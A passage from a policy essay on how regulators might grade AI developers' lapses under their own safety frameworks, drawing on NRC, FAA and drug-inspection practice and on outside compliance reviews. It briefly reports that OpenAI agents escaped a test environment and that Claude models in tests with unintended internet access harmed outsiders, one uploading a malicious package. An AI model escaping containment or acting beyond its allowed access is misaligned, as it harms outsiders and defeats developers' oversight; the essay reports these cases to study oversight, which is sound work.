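Loss of control is different because OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment in July, so by September a reader of the company's safety documents had a strong reason to look for an assessment of that risk. Without one, the reader could not tell whether OpenAI had judged the danger small or large, or had not assessed it at all.

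The right grade depends mainly on whether OpenAI made an unpublished assessment before the release. If it did, the lapse resembles a late report, and how serious it is depends on what an overseer would have done with the information. If it didn't, OpenAI lacked evidence that its own framework required, which is closer to a drug plant using an unvalidated process. California could find out by asking for the dated assessment. Until OpenAI produces it, treating the lapse as serious seems fair, since only the company can settle the question.

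#### Claude models in outside systems

The Claude incidents show the opposite pattern. They harmed outsiders, and one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. If someone had checked the test environments' connections first, Anthropic would presumably have stopped the tests or cut the connections.

Yet Anthropic told overseers about the incidents by disclosing them, and its later review recovered some of the evidence about what else had happened in its tests. Mowshowitz objects that the company noticed the unintended internet access only because events at OpenAI prompted that review, so the earlier lack of alarms had proved very little. Even so, a regulator who considered only what overseers know and what can be proved would grade the incidents near the bottom of the scale, which is plainly wrong.

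The most serious test result should probably set the grade, which is how NRC security inspectors treat a deficiency with several examples. Averaging the results would be worse, because four reassuring answers could offset one that shows a break-in. The drawback is that five tests give a critic five chances to call a lapse serious. A grader should therefore need evidence for the result that sets the grade, and an answer of "unknown" should lead to further questions instead of counting as a yes.

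### Rules that developers write for themselves

A developer writes its own framework, can amend it, and usually decides whether it has complied. A companion commentary on Anthropic's policy describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and notes that the company can change the contents at any time. This control is a reason to grade a developer's procedural lapses more strictly than a reactor operator's. Mowshowitz argues that developers should honor their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a breach does not count. A company's promise to stop at a certain point is useful only if the company keeps it when it would rather continue.

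But strict grading gives developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises. Mowshowitz himself accepts that if developers could never loosen a rule, they would never write a strict one. He still wants a much higher bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event.

The NRC can issue a finding when a reactor operator breaches a standard it set for itself and intended to meet, even though the breach is not a legal violation. If lapses under AI frameworks were graded the same way, missing a deadline would count, but missing a target that the developer expressly calls optional would not. Anthropic's roadmap goals fall in the second group, although GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company thinks missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

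California is stricter than the NRC in this respect, because it treats a breach of a developer's own framework as a violation. There is good reason for this, since an AI developer's framework contains most of the detailed protections there are. A reactor operator's own standards supplement detailed NRC rules, so the basic protections stay in place even when the NRC is lenient about those standards.

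A grader should use the version of the framework in force on the day of the lapse, and a later amendment should not reduce the grade. For example, Anthropic later switched to a longer testing interval, but its earlier evaluations still count as late.

#### Vague commitments

Some lapses are hard to grade because it is unclear whether they are breaches. The version of Anthropic's policy that applied to Mythos Preview did not define public deployment. It also gave the company 30 days to discuss certain internal models, starting when Anthropic "determined" that a model qualified, but set no deadline for that determination. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since February 24. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* leaves open whether the company missed the 30-day deadline, and calls for definitions clear enough that several disinterested observers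 would reach the same answer.

NRC inspectors can drop a case when it is unclear whether a breach occurred and any breach would be of very low significance. An AI regulator could use this test to drop a dispute over when a model card was due. The test would not cover the dispute over OpenAI's reading of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, because if the watchdog is right, the company may have released a model without a protection it needed.

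The precedent applies only partly, because an AI developer wrote the unclear sentence and gains from it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a regulator could do the same with frameworks. That would encourage clearer drafting, but it could punish a company for failing to foresee a new kind of release. A fair compromise would be for the regulator to drop the first case involving an unclear sentence if its significance is low, require the developer to clarify the text, and grade any later breach normally.

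#### No resident inspector

AI developers have no resident inspectors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks remains limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist. If outsiders discover only one lapse in ten, and each discovered lapse brings a $1 million penalty, a lapse costs the developer $100,000 on average. This is a reason to treat discovered lapses severely.

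However, many lapses come to light because the developer disclosed them. Anthropic reported its own late evaluations. Its August report also described agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring, and Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to. If every such disclosure led to a severe penalty, developers would probably disclose less.

The two arguments conflict less if regulators grade a lapse separately from deciding the penalty, as the FAA does. They could grade a disclosed lapse at its true severity, then reduce or waive the penalty because the company found, reported and fixed it. Extra strictness makes most sense for lapses that hide information or destroy evidence, because without an inspector on site, nobody else can replace the missing record. It isn't needed for a late test that is accurately dated and fully recorded.

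Small lapses may also matter when they form a pattern. The post about Mythos Preview concludes that the details hardly affect the risk of catastrophe, except that they may show that an organization can't follow its own checklist. One late document is weak evidence of that, but several with the same cause would be a reason to grade them together.

### Outside compliance reviews

The most developed substitute proposed for an inspector is a review by an independent firm. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which asks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework is good enough. A company with a very weak framework could pass a compliance review. When they wrote in May 2025, only Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews.

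The paper discusses measuring compliance at length but says very little about ranking failures. In the simplest version, a reviewer marks each promise in the framework as pass or fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. These marks show how fully the company kept a promise, but not how much the promise mattered. An evaluation completed three days late and one that left out half the dangerous tasks might both be marked "partially compliant."

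A more detailed version translates each promise into specific controls that a reviewer can check. In the paper's example, a developer wants its safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) to stay accurate after release. The reviewer answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether two employees are responsible for monitoring the safety case, whether a procedure exists for escalating incidents, and whether the team meets after each release. A company that lacks only the meeting would have four of the five controls, the same as a company that lacks only the escalation procedure, though lacking the procedure is probably much more dangerous.

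Reviewers could use the five tests to separate such cases, but they would need different skills for different tests. An auditor can tell that a report was late by comparing two dates. Judging whether a missing evaluation would have been the main evidence of safety requires someone who understands the evaluation. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms highly for compliance work but poorly for AI expertise. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR the other way round, so they suggest combining the two.

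Key areas could also provide a rough grade. A company would decide which failures must delay a release before it knows which ones the reviewer will find. But the company would choose the areas itself and could ignore findings it disagreed with. A regulator or an independent board could choose the areas instead. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust did not request one for the August report, according to Mowshowitz.

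An annual review is better at finding patterns than single lapses. Suppose a developer's staff carry out 100 required checks in a year and the reviewer examines 20 at random. The reviewer has a 20 percent chance of seeing a late check if there was only one, and about a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one if there were ten. A review before each major release could look at every check the release depended on, but companies would probably resist the delay.

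Reviewers and employees may also have reasons to keep grades low. A reviewing firm that wants to be hired again may avoid harsh findings, and employees may hold back what they know if they fear retaliation or want to protect their pay. A written finding can also increase the company's legal risk, because it may show that managers knew about a danger and did not act. Published definitions for each grade would help, since a lenient reviewer would at least have to explain why a missing safety assessment was minor.

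Drug inspectors treat the lack of a proper internal inspection program as a major deficiency, even if every product is sound. An AI regulator could do the same with a developer that never checks whether it follows its own framework. Such a developer may have no recorded lapses simply because nobody has looked for them.
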